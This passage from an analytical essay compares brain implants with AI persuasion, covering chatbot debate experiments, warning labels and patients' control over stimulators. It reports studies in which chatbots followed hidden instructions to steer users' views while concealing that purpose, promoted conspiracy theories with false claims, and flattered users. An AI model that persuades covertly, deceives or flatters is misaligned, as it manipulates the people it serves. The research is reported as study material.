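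One of the six, whom Gilbert calls Patient 6, had lived with severe epilepsy for 45 years. The device's warnings let her take medication in time to prevent seizures. She told him the device gradually became part of her, until "it became me." When the company failed and she had to have the implant removed, she felt she had lost herself.

Patient 6 may have come to live more confidently because reliable warnings gave her good reason to feel safe. That is a more ordinary explanation than that the electrodes altered her personality, and it would be a mistake to conclude that they did. On Douglas's theory, much of this change would be responsive to reasons. Clark and Chalmers might compare her device to Otto's notebook. But her case shows that a device can leave every decision to its user and still become something she can hardly imagine living without.

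Of the other five, three were happy to rely on the device without feeling that it had changed who they were, one usually ignored it, and one became depressed and said that it "made me feel I had no control". Gilbert worries that once people realize the device predicts seizures better than they do, they will stop listening to their own judgment. Following the better predictor is often sensible for seizures, but it would be less sensible to trust a device's advice as much on something it predicted badly.

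### What the user can check on a screen

All these devices show their users something, but the important change often happens outside what they display. The table lists what a user can see, what remains hidden, and possible ways to find out more.

| Device | What the user can see | What the screen doesn't show | How to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor with an adaptive decoder | Where the cursor goes | How much the user's own brain activity has changed | Make small random changes to the decoder and measure the response |
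| Decoded neurofeedback | The size of the disk | Which perception, fear or preference the training targets | Reveal the target before training and test for changes afterward |
| Speech decoder with a language model | The finished sentence | Which words the brain signals supported | Show alternatives, or the output without the language model |
| Seizure warning | The warning itself | How far the user has come to depend on it | Keep a record of when the user follows or ignores warnings |

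The speech decoder is the easiest of these to fix because a user who sees a wrong word can reject it, even without knowing where it came from. Hidden neurofeedback is the hardest because the disk looks the same whatever the researchers reward.

Showing users more would also give them more to do, and someone who had to approve every word might communicate so slowly that the language model's help was wasted. Nagarajan therefore proposes that a system should act quickly when the brain signals are clear and little is at stake, and ask for confirmation when the signals are unclear or a mistake would be serious. For example, it would make sense to check a message to a doctor about medication, but not every joke to a friend.

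## How far conversation with AI changes minds

Most people who read an AI's output have no implant and are free to dispute every sentence. Hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose chatbots each week, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). That paper's experiments, and several others from 2026, measure how much such conversations change what people think.

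### Debate champions against AI

People rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with an AI or a person who argued for it, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the policies, got about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with the unrelated chat, the debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points more, professional canvassers by 6.9, ordinary online workers by 4.7 and the AI systems by about 13. Among people initially opposed to a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, against 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

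Forty-three of the debaters returned for coaching. They practiced against the AI that had beaten them and could look up what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The AI normally replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

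The restriction cut the AI's checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Among both humans and AI, the groups that made more claims persuaded more. If the AI's advantage comes from the amount of information it delivers, a screen is a far better way to deliver it than an electrode. Sending the word "hola" from India to France with magnetic pulses took more than an hour.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether people would donate money. After a chat with an AI or one of 18 canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. They increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the baseline, compared with 21.3 pence for the AI. The chats were all in text, so canvassers may do better in person.

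Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. But Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

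Participants in those experiments had a set topic to discuss. In everyday use, a chatbot would have to wait for a political topic to come up or raise it unprompted. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built their own chatbot to test its influence under those conditions in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota and gave them four weeks to get used to the chatbot.

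They then randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end each user in one of these groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

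The hidden arguments shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a study of this size. The open conversation shifted it by 21 percentage points. On a five-point scale built from three questions, which can detect smaller changes, the shifts were 0.05 points for the hidden arguments and 0.49 for the open conversation.

The two groups saw very different amounts of argument, which weakens the evidence that hidden influence is less effective than open influence. Four in ten users in the hidden-argument group never saw basic income mentioned. When the chatbot did mention it, it typically used 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Velez and colleagues also measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while some of the hidden arguments were weeks old when their effect was measured. Exposure alone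 doesn't explain the gap, however. Even among people who received an argument because of the hidden instructions, the estimated effect was only about a fifth of the open conversation's.

An earlier test on the same users helps show whether the hidden arguments about basic income had little effect because they were hidden or because they were brief. The researchers paid the users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had instructions to be either positive or balanced about it. The positive version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people's answers vary), about five times the effect of the basic income arguments. More than half of that shift remained three weeks later. These users couldn't see the chatbot's instructions either, so a chatbot with a hidden purpose can still persuade people who are already discussing the subject with it.

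Hiding persuasion for weeks is harder, because users become suspicious when a chatbot keeps returning to one subject. Even the restrained version made users slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. Electrodes involve a similar trade-off, since Sarah, the depression patient, could feel stronger bursts. But her device could deliver hundreds of imperceptible bursts a day, while the chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. The weak effect of hidden argument in this experiment is therefore poor evidence of what hidden stimulation could do.

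### When the AI finishes the sentence

A writing assistant can influence a user's opinion on a subject without having to bring it up, because the user has already chosen it. In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch, more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people whose assistant favored one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it, and more likely to say afterward that they held that opinion.

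*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in two experiments with 2,582 people, on topics including the death penalty and whether felons should vote. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at roughly half a point on a five-point scale, even for people who didn't accept the suggested text. That is about as large as the effect of the open conversation about basic income. Most users didn't notice the bias or the change in their own views. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions also moved people more than ready-made arguments did.

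Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens in *Reactive Writers*. They replayed writing sessions to 19 people and asked what they had been thinking at each point, then analyzed logs from 1,291 sessions. A suggestion appeared whenever the writer paused for about two seconds, often before the writer had worked out what to say. Writers then considered whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of searching their memories for ideas. Topics raised in suggestions tended to appear in the essays, even after the researchers accounted for text the writers had directly accepted.

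The writers felt fully in control because they could always edit the result. They did control the words, but feeling in control was little evidence of where the ideas had come from. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), people wrote a paragraph stating an opinion and then edited an AI's version of it. They preferred the AI's version in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it expressed their opinion better than their own had. Some of them may well have been right, but someone who recognizes an opinion as their own only after reading it can't easily tell whether they held it before.

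### Inputs designed for a brain region

Researchers can also target particular brain areas through the eyes and ears. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*, a review, describes the usual method for images:

1. Record how the brain responds to many ordinary images.
2. Train a neural network to predict those responses.
3. Use the network to generate an image that it predicts will produce the desired response.
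4. Show the image and measure what the brain does.

In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used generated images to activate neurons in monkeys' V4, an area partway along the brain's visual pathway. The images resembled no natural object, but they made the target neurons about 40% more active than natural images did, according to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*. The team also tried to excite one site while keeping others quiet. Science News' *An AI used art to control monkeys’ brain cells* reports that the generated images did this significantly better than real-world ones at 25 of 33 sites.

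Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, applied the idea to sentences. Five people read 1,000 six-word sentences in a scanner, and the team trained a model to predict how strongly the brain's language areas would respond to any sentence. They searched about 1.8 million sentences for those with the highest and lowest predicted responses, then showed these to three new people. The sentences with the highest predictions produced a response 85.7% above that of ordinary sentences, and those with the lowest produced a response 97.5% below. When the team grouped sentences of the same type together and showed them to four other people, the differences shrank to 12.9% and 56.6%.

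The language areas responded strongly to "Turin loves me not, nor will," one of the "high" sentences, partly because it is surprising and hard to parse. But reading it would not give anyone a new belief about Turin. "We were sitting on the couch" was among the sentences that produced the least activity.

Later experiments aimed at smaller or deeper targets. In *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories* (Antonello, Singh and colleagues, 2024), a language model wrote stories in which each paragraph focused on a theme, such as food preparation, that was expected to activate one tiny spot in a particular person's brain. Activity rose at 41 of the 51 spots tested in three people. *NeuroVolve* (Chen, Jamison and colleagues, 2025) generated pictures to raise or lower activity in the amygdala, where stimulation had made one veteran euphoric and another want to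 punch something. The pictures meant to raise activity mostly showed faces with strong expressions. They did so in six people whose brain data had not been used to build the model, but no more than the best ordinary photographs did. The pictures meant to lower activity had no significant effect.

An AI can therefore use a picture to target a chosen part of the brain without an implant, and the viewer would not know what the picture was for. The direct-indirect distinction again separates methods with the same neural target. For now, though, pictures of laughing faces, which advertisers have long used, work about as well as optimized ones.

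### The routes side by side

The table compares these methods with the two main kinds of stimulation.

| Route | What it can specify | How many people it can reach | Measured effect | Does the person see the input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open argument by a chatbot | Any claim | Potentially hundreds of millions, if they agree to talk about the subject | About 13 points on a 0–100 scale of agreement (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Yes |
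| Hidden argument by a chatbot | Any claim, when the conversation allows it | The same users, but few conversations offer an opening | 0.05 points on a five-point scale (Velez and colleagues) | Sees the words but not the instructions |
| Biased writing suggestions | A position on the subject the user is writing about | Anyone who uses a writing assistant | Roughly 0.5 points on a five-point scale (Particle.news) | Sees the suggestion but usually misses the bias |
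| Sentences chosen for a brain response | More or less activity in an area, but no chosen belief | In principle any reader, though tests involved a handful | 12.9% or 85.7% more activity in language areas, depending on the set-up (Tuckute and colleagues) | Sees the sentence but not its target |
| Stimulated touch | Roughly where a touch is and how strong it feels | A few research participants | One man's median time on arm tasks fell from 20.9 to 10.2 seconds | Feels it, but may not be able to tell a false touch from a true one |
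| Mood stimulation | A change of state, with no claim attached | People with a suitable implant | Sarah's depression score fell from 33 to 14 in 12 days | Often neither sees nor feels it |

Effects on opinion and effects of stimulation are measured on different scales, and no calculation can convert a 19-point drop on a depression scale into points of agreement with a policy. A stronger response in the brain's language areas also isn't the same as a stronger belief.

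The 21 points in the basic income experiment are a change in the share of people who support a policy, while the 13 points for AI against the debaters are an average movement along a scale, so the two figures can't be compared directly. The 0.49-point shift on the five-point scale is a better comparison with the 13 points. It is about 12% of the scale's full length, so one open conversation had a very similar effect in the two experiments.

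### Whether persuasion by argument is manipulation

Perhaps none of this is worrying as long as the AI gives people arguments. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which offers reasons that people can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. On this reading, someone who supports a policy after hearing 37 claims about it has simply learned something. Douglas's test would probably give the same result, provided that the claims were what changed the person's mind.

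False claims persuaded people about as much as true ones. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. How much participants thought the AI had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was wrong. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI systems argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The AI could substantially raise or lower belief, and people rated the AI that promoted the theories as more informative.

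*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which an AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, apparently because they thought its position was fixed, and they were persuaded more.

However, the participants could still respond to reasons. Later corrections reversed the effect of the arguments for conspiracy theories, and the AI was much worse at promoting the theories when it was told to say only accurate things. On the trickery account, a chatbot that misleads people with false claims therefore manipulates them, much as a swindler does. The defense of persuasion is sound for good arguments, but it does little to protect a reader who can't tell them from bad ones.

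Conversation could also be the greater danger at present without being the worse kind of influence, because it can carry a specific political claim to millions of people and no stimulator can. But Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that the large effects seen in experiments also occur outside them. Campaigns were still experimenting with AI text messages in October, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). The main obstacle seems to be getting people to spend 15 minutes discussing policy with a machine. Writing assistants largely avoid it because people open them for their own reasons and may use them every day.

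## Whether knowing that an input is artificial lets a person discount it

People who use a writing assistant know that software is suggesting the words, but biased suggestions can still change their opinions. Someone with an implant may likewise know that an electrical current is causing what they feel. This knowledge protects them only if they can give the input less weight because of where it came from.

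Knowing that an input is artificial could change the experience, the belief a person forms from it, or what the person does. Visual illusions show that belief can change when experience does not. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads on one point outward and those on the other point inward. Measuring the lines convinces people that they are equal, but they still look unequal. Similarly, people can feel a touch on a finger when an electrode stimulates the brain, even though they know that nothing is touching the finger.

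People don't always act on what they believe. Some users of Bach-y-Rita's dental chair ducked when the image grew, before they could think about the zoom lever. People can also act as before even when they have time to think. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans posts with misleading AI-generated images. Labeling the images as AI-generated reduced belief in the posts' claims but hardly changed how likely people said they were to share the posts. That may be reasonable, because people also share pictures they find funny.

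### Conditions for correcting an influence

In 1994 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke reviewed research on "mental contamination", their name for unwanted influences on people's judgments, emotions and behavior. To correct for such an influence, they argued, a person needs four things:

1. Awareness that the influence is occurring.
2. Motivation to correct it.
3. Knowledge of its direction and size.
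4. Enough control over their response to make the correction.

Simply knowing about a bias has unpredictable results. Econlib's *overcoming bias* (2010) quotes Wilson and Brekke's summary of studies in which people were warned about a bias. In some studies the bias disappeared, while in others people corrected too little, too much or not at all. For example, people who have just been thinking about kindness tend to judge a stranger as kinder than they otherwise would. If they realize why kindness is on their minds, they often judge the stranger as less kind than normal. Researchers have since failed to reproduce some well-known results of this type, but overcorrection is easy to understand because, as *Reactance to Transgressors* points out, people have trouble estimating how large a bias is.

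Knowing where a bias comes from can help a person discount it. In an experiment in *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, repeating selected information shifted participants' ratings. The shift was much smaller, though still present, when the researchers warned participants that the repetitions came from speakers with vested interests.

People can also fail to discount information because they can't control how it affects their judgment. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, gave judges hypothetical cases containing information they were legally required to disregard. The judges had trouble ignoring settlement demands and a private conversation between a lawyer and client, even when they had ruled the information inadmissible themselves. They could ignore some information, such as what police had found in a search when deciding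 whether the search was justified.

The judges probably had a harder task than an implant user would. Much of the information they had to disregard was relevant to the truth, so they had to reason as if they didn't know it. An implant user who learns that a sensation of touch was artificial has lost a reason to believe that anything touched them.

### Blaming the weather for a mood

The best-known evidence that people can discount a mood comes from Schwarz and Clore's *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983). In one experiment, 61 students described a happy or sad event from their lives in vivid detail, which changed their mood. They then rated how satisfied they were with their lives. Sad students gave lower ratings, unless the researchers had led them to think the room might be making them feel bad.

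In the other experiment, the researchers interviewed 84 people by telephone on sunny or rainy days. People were less satisfied with their lives when it was raining. But if the interviewer first asked about the weather, people on rainy days were about as satisfied as people on sunny days. Schwarz and Clore concluded that people treat their mood as information about their lives and stop doing so when they can blame it on something irrelevant.

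Later data cast doubt on the weather result. The statistics blog Data Colada compares it with a much larger study that followed the same people over time, which let researchers remove the stable differences between people that accounted for half of the variation in life satisfaction. The blog concludes that the existing data are "overwhelmingly inconsistent" with an effect of the day's weather on how satisfied people say they are. It adds that this does not refute the theory about mood, and it reports Schwarz's reply that the 1983 study was about misattribution, not weather.

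Schwarz's reply is fair, but if rain doesn't lower people's ratings, people in the telephone experiment had no effect to discount. The experiment with students avoids this problem because it changed their moods directly, but it divided only 61 people among several conditions, so it is weak evidence by current standards.

If the theory is right, two details matter for implants. Students in a good mood did not discount it when the researchers gave them another explanation for it, perhaps because people seldom ask why they feel well. A patient whose stimulator cheers her up may therefore be less likely to correct for it than one whose stimulator makes her gloomy. The girl who laughed under stimulation attributed her laughter to the doctors in front of her. The sad students wrongly blamed the room for a mood that their own memories had caused. If a company falsely told a man that his implant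 was causing his unease about a contract, he might likewise ignore a feeling he had good reason to trust.

### Labels on messages from AI

The simplest warning about a chatbot's argument is a label saying that an AI wrote it. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy. Some were told that an expert AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. The messages moved support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it, but neither label significantly changed how much the message moved them.

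Earlier findings seemed more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people rated arguments labeled as AI-written less persuasive than identical ones labeled as human-written. But people can call an argument unpersuasive and still change their minds after reading it, which is why Gallegos and colleagues measured support before and after.

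Their readers may also have had no good reason to discount the messages, since the researchers had corrected the factual errors. A label that reduced belief in everything an AI wrote would make people less accurate whenever the AI was right. The Debrief reports a worse result from another study, in which an AI label made accurate information seem less credible and often made misinformation seem more credible.

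Readers told that "an AI wrote this" also don't learn which way the message is likely to mislead them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a more informative warning in an experiment where 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy. The conversation moved participants by 12.6 points out of 100 with no label and by 13.1 with a prominent AI label. It moved a third group by only 6.3 points. That group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its purpose.

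The plain label added little, because at least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI. People who saw the instructions learned the direction of the influence and argued back more. But the researchers tested all of this information together, so people may have reacted mainly to the order to hide the purpose. The experiment also doesn't show that 6.3 points was the right amount for people to move. Someone who learned sound facts from the chatbot might have been justified in moving further.

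Warnings seem to help less against flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that treated their behavior as justified. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot slightly less than people who saw no banner, but were about as convinced that they were in the right and no more willing to make amends.

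Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, and the warnings did not change that feeling. The banner may also have been too vague. It said that the chatbot *may* agree wrongly, so people still had to decide whether it was doing so in their case. By contrast, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told people exactly what the chatbot in their study would argue. Everyone in the flattery experiment talked to the same flattering chatbot, so the experiment cannot show how much influence the flattery had for the warnings to remove.

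### Calculating how far to trust a false warning

People can work out how much to discount an input if they can check what it indicates. Suppose a blind man has an implant that produces a flash to signal an obstacle ahead. In this invented example, there is an obstacle 10% of the time, and the implant flashes for 90% of obstacles but also for 5% of the times the path is clear.

Now suppose someone breaks into the device and forces a signal 30% of the time, whether or not there is an obstacle. The device works normally the rest of the time. The table shows the results over 2,000 moments, 200 of them with an obstacle.

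| State of the device | Signals with an obstacle | Signals with a clear path | Chance that a signal means an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 180 | 90 | 180 ÷ 270 = 67% |
| Signal forced 30% of the time | 186 | 603 | 186 ÷ 789 = 24% |

The 603 false signals consist of 540 that the intruder forces and 63 ordinary false alarms from the remaining 1,260 moments with a clear path. In general, if the intruder forces the signal a fraction q of the time, the chance of an obstacle after a signal is

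0.1(0.9 + 0.1q) ÷ [0.1(0.9 + 0.1q) + 0.9(0.05 + 0.95q)].

This gives 41% if the intruder forces the signal a tenth of the time and 17% if he forces it half the time. If the signal is always on, it carries no information, and the chance is the original 10%. A man who knows only that somebody is interfering therefore can't tell how far to lower his estimate. But he shouldn't lower it below 10%, because signals forced at random are no evidence that the path is clear.

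Even after he discounts the flash, the 24% chance of an obstacle is more than twice the usual chance, so he should probably slow down and reach out with his cane. He can trust the absence of a flash as much as before, because the intruder can add signals but not remove them. When there is no flash, the chance of an obstacle is about 1.2% with or without the intruder.

His cane also lets him detect the problem without knowing about the intruder, because about three-quarters of the signals are now false instead of the usual third. Players in the BrainNet game had similar feedback when they learned to discount the unreliable sender's flashes.

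### Why the method fails for a mood

Hit rates and false alarm rates don't apply to a mood shift, because a mood shift doesn't indicate that something is present. Suppose a woman whose stimulator has made her more cheerful rates a job offer 7 out of 10. Without the current, her rating would be 6.5 if it had added half a point, but 4 if it had added three. She might accept the job at 6.5 and refuse it at 4, and she can't find out which rating is right with a physical check, such as reaching out with a cane.

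She could judge the offer again with the device off, but her mood might take days to change, and turning off a treatment for depression could be dangerous. If she then rated the offer lower, that rating might reflect her illness and be no more accurate. Researchers could estimate the device's average effect on her judgments by varying the settings at random over many weeks, but its effect on this decision could be quite different.

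Even a precise estimate of how much the current has changed her mood might not be enough. A good mood could make the salary seem better and the long commute easier to bear, and it could keep her from thinking of a problem at all. Taking points off her final rating of the job would not bring that problem to mind. She can still protect herself somewhat by asking a friend or by writing down beforehand what she wants from a job, since neither requires that estimate.

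### Mr. Truetemp

The philosopher Keith Lehrer used an imaginary implant in 1990 to ask what people need to know about the source of a belief. *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* quotes the case in full. A surgeon secretly gives Mr. Truetemp a tiny thermometer connected to a computer in his head, which makes him think of the correct temperature. He is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so often, but he never checks a thermometer. The device also makes him accept the thoughts without reflection.

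Lehrer denies that Truetemp *knows* it is 104 degrees, because Truetemp has no idea whether such thoughts are reliable. The case is an objection to process reliabilism, a theory associated with Alvin Goldman, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Truetemp's beliefs easily meet this condition. A reliabilist can accept that Truetemp does know the temperature, but many people find this hard to believe.

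Virtue theories instead ask about the person's abilities or character. *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* argues that Truetemp has no skill at telling the temperature because, unlike an archer, he never practiced or had instruction. He also lacks curiosity and conscientiousness about his temperature beliefs. He isn't to blame for that, since the surgery caused it, but he can still lack knowledge on either version of the theory. UC Davis' *Lecture Notes, Lehrer's Theory of Knowledge, Chapter 7* describes a compromise based on a distinction made by Ernest Sosa. Truetemp could have "animal knowledge", which requires no reflection, without having the "reflective knowledge" that interests Lehrer.

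Beebe (2004), in *Reliabilism, Truetemp and new perceptual faculties*, defends reliabilism by arguing that Lehrer's story omits the long and difficult adaptation real people go through when they acquire a new way of perceiving. Beebe thinks readers who imagine Truetemp adapting this way will no longer find his beliefs unjustified. This is plausible for cochlear implants, which take months to get used to. But their users also know they have an implant, and other people can correct them, so their trust rests on more than a reliable process.

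If someone tells Truetemp about the device and shows him that it is accurate, he gains the information that Lehrer thought he lacked. If they tell him instead that an outsider often makes it give the wrong temperature, most reliabilists would agree with Lehrer that he should trust it less. He might be unable to, because the device also makes him accept the thoughts it produces. He would be aware of the influence and might want to correct it, but he would lack the control that Wilson and Brekke's fourth condition requires.

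### The four conditions applied

The table applies Wilson and Brekke's conditions to a touch sensation from an implant, a mood caused by stimulation, a word suggested by a speech decoder and an argument from a chatbot. The answers are judgments based on the evidence so far and would vary from person to person.

| Input | Is the person aware of the influence? | Do they want to correct it? | Do they know its direction and size? | Can they correct it? |
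|---|---|---|---|---|
| False touch on a robotic hand | If they can see the hand or someone warns them | Usually, because they may drop something | Yes, if they can check enough touches | Their belief, yes; a quick movement, perhaps not |
| Good mood from a stimulator | Often not | Less often, because it is pleasant | Perhaps the direction, rarely the size | Only partly, since the mood affects the judgment |
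| Decoder's suggested word | They see the word but not why it appeared | Less when correction is slow | They may know it favors common phrases | Yes, by rejecting the word |
| Chatbot's argument | They see the argument but may not know its purpose | If they distrust the purpose | The direction, if someone discloses it | Partly |

People often defer to a suggestion they know comes from a machine. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, they switched to its answer about a third of the time. They knew it was an AI but not that it was biased. The user of a speech decoder has an advantage over them because she usually knows which word she was trying to say.

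Rejecting later suggestions may not undo what a person learned from earlier ones. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes experiments from 2023 in which people classified images in a simulated medical task with help from a biased AI. After the help stopped, they kept making the same kind of mistake as the AI. A decoder user who had gotten used to phrases it often suggested might likewise keep using them when writing without it.

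Of the inputs in the table, the false touch is easier to check than the chatbot's argument, because the person can often just look. The mood is the hardest to check, although it comes from electrodes, as the touch does. A person's ability to discount an input seems to depend more on whether they can check it than on whether it entered through the brain.

### A test with implant users

That conclusion relies heavily on studies of people without implants, such as BrainNet and the mood and label studies. The experiments on artificial touch described earlier did not test whether users could discount signals they knew might be false.

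Researchers could test this with people who already have electrodes that produce a sense of touch and who control a robotic hand. A screen would hide the hand while it closed on a block or on nothing. The computer would sometimes add a false touch, and participants would have agreed in advance that this could happen. After each attempt, they would report how real the touch felt, estimate the chance that the hand was holding the block, and choose whether to lift it. Lifting a block would earn points, and lifting an empty hand would lose them. Researchers could then measure separately how the false touch changed what participants felt, believed and did.

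In some sessions the researchers would say nothing more about false touches. In others they would say that some touches were false, give the exact rate, or also show participants after each attempt whether the block had been there. They could compare each estimate with the correct probability, calculated as in the obstacle example. A participant who said 50% when the correct probability was 24% would be discounting the touch too little.

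The most useful comparison would repeat all of this with two other signals, a buzz on skin where the participant has normal feeling and the word "contact" on a screen. If people corrected properly for the word and the buzz but not for the cortical touch, that would be evidence that writing to the brain makes an input harder to discount. If they did equally well with all three, the result would favor Levy's view that the route doesn't matter in itself. Only a handful of people could take part, so each would need hundreds of attempts with every signal.

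A similar test for mood would be harder to run, because there is no hidden block to show whether a cheerful person has corrected by the right amount. Researchers could vary the stimulation within safe limits, ask patients to rate unrelated things such as job offers, and tell them on randomly chosen days whether the setting had changed. If the ratings rose with the current just as much on the days when patients were told, knowing would not have helped them correct for it.

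## How a user can refuse an input: consent, off switches and law

A patient may be able to switch off a brain stimulator even if she can't tell how much it has swayed her judgment. Switching it off stops the input, whereas someone who disbelieves a chatbot still receives the input but rejects its content. A change of mood contains no claim that a patient could doubt, so people with mood stimulators depend much more on an off switch than chatbot users do.

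### Agreeing to an implant and its limits

The first chance to refuse comes before surgery. A competent adult can decline an implant, or ask what the device will be able to do and what will happen to it when a trial ends. But people who have run out of other treatments may not think that far ahead. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* (Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 publications on removing implants and cites one trial participant who "did not really focus on the end" beyond hoping for relief.

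Patients can also agree to some kinds of stimulation and not others. Sarah's depression implant had fixed limits of this kind, but the imaginary patient X's did not. In practice, doctors and manufacturers set these limits. A patient can ask what they are, but has little way to check whether the device still stays within them after a software update.

### Controllers and records

Many people with deep brain stimulators have a handheld controller that turns the current on or off. Some doctors also let patients choose between settings or adjust the current within a fixed range. The epilepsy device that Sarah's team used has a simpler control, a magnet that pauses stimulation while the patient holds it over the implant.

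None of these controls lets a patient refuse one burst out of 300 in a day, especially not one she can't feel. A wider range would not always give her more control either. If the current made her euphoric, as it did one veteran in the study by Lai and colleagues, she might see no reason to turn it down.

Some newer stimulators store several weeks of brain signals and stimulation current, mainly for the doctor. Patients can ask to see this record, but few could interpret it without help. A light that came on with each burst of stimulation would show the patient when it happened, though hundreds of flashes a day would soon become a nuisance. Neither the record nor the light would show how much a burst had changed the patient's mood.

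An attacker who gains unauthorized access to an implant might be able to override the user's controls, so the user's ability to refuse an input also depends on the device's security.

### When the current stops

Illness often keeps people from using the off switch. Tremor can return within minutes when a Parkinson's patient turns off a stimulator. Vooijs and colleagues found reports of a few patients who had life-threatening crises after losing stimulation, with dangerous changes in heart rate and blood pressure. Two others had crises because they could not afford an emergency replacement for their device. For such patients, stopping safely would require medical supervision and probably another treatment at the ready.

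Stimulation can also affect a person's ability to decide whether to stop it. Ligthart, Dore-Horgan and Meynen (2025), in *The Negative Dimension*, describe a man whose stimulator had successfully treated his Tourette's syndrome. A year after surgery, certain higher currents began to put him into a childlike state. He returned to normal at lower currents but could not remember the episodes. He would have had difficulty objecting during them, and afterward he would have needed someone to tell him they had happened.

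A harder case is that of a woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder who asked to continue stimulation because it made her noticeably happier, though it did nothing for her disorder. Being happier is a good reason to continue, so her doctors could not dismiss her request just because the stimulation had helped to produce it. But they could not tell from the request alone whether she would have wanted the same thing with the device off.

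As one safeguard, doctors could ask patients before treatment which changes would worry them, and let a relative request a review if those changes appeared. The doctor could then lower the current, if that was safe, and ask the patient again. This would be weaker than the Ulysses arrangement that Morente Parra discusses, because the patient's earlier answers could require a review but could not determine the final decision.

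### Getting an implant taken out

Switching a device off leaves the electrodes in the brain. Removing them takes another operation, which has its own risks. Vooijs and colleagues cite an average cost of $12,729 for removing a deep brain stimulator. Insurers may not cover the removal of an experimental implant, so a trial participant who wants it out could have to pay.

Research on removal focuses on medical reasons, partly because most of it appeared in medical journals. Of the 100 publications, 83 reported medical complications as a reason, most often infection, and only 12 touched on the patient's autonomy. As a result, nobody knows how often people ask for removal and don't get it.

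### When the user wants to keep it

Rita Leggett, by contrast, wanted to keep her implant. She is probably the woman Gilbert and colleagues earlier called Patient 6, whose implant warned her of seizures. When the trial ran out of money, her husband looked into a second mortgage so that she could keep the device. She described switching it off as the start of a period of mourning. Although she eventually agreed to the removal, Zhao and Lin (2026) call it non-voluntary in *Consent in flux*. That seems fair, because her alternative was to keep an implant that nobody would maintain.

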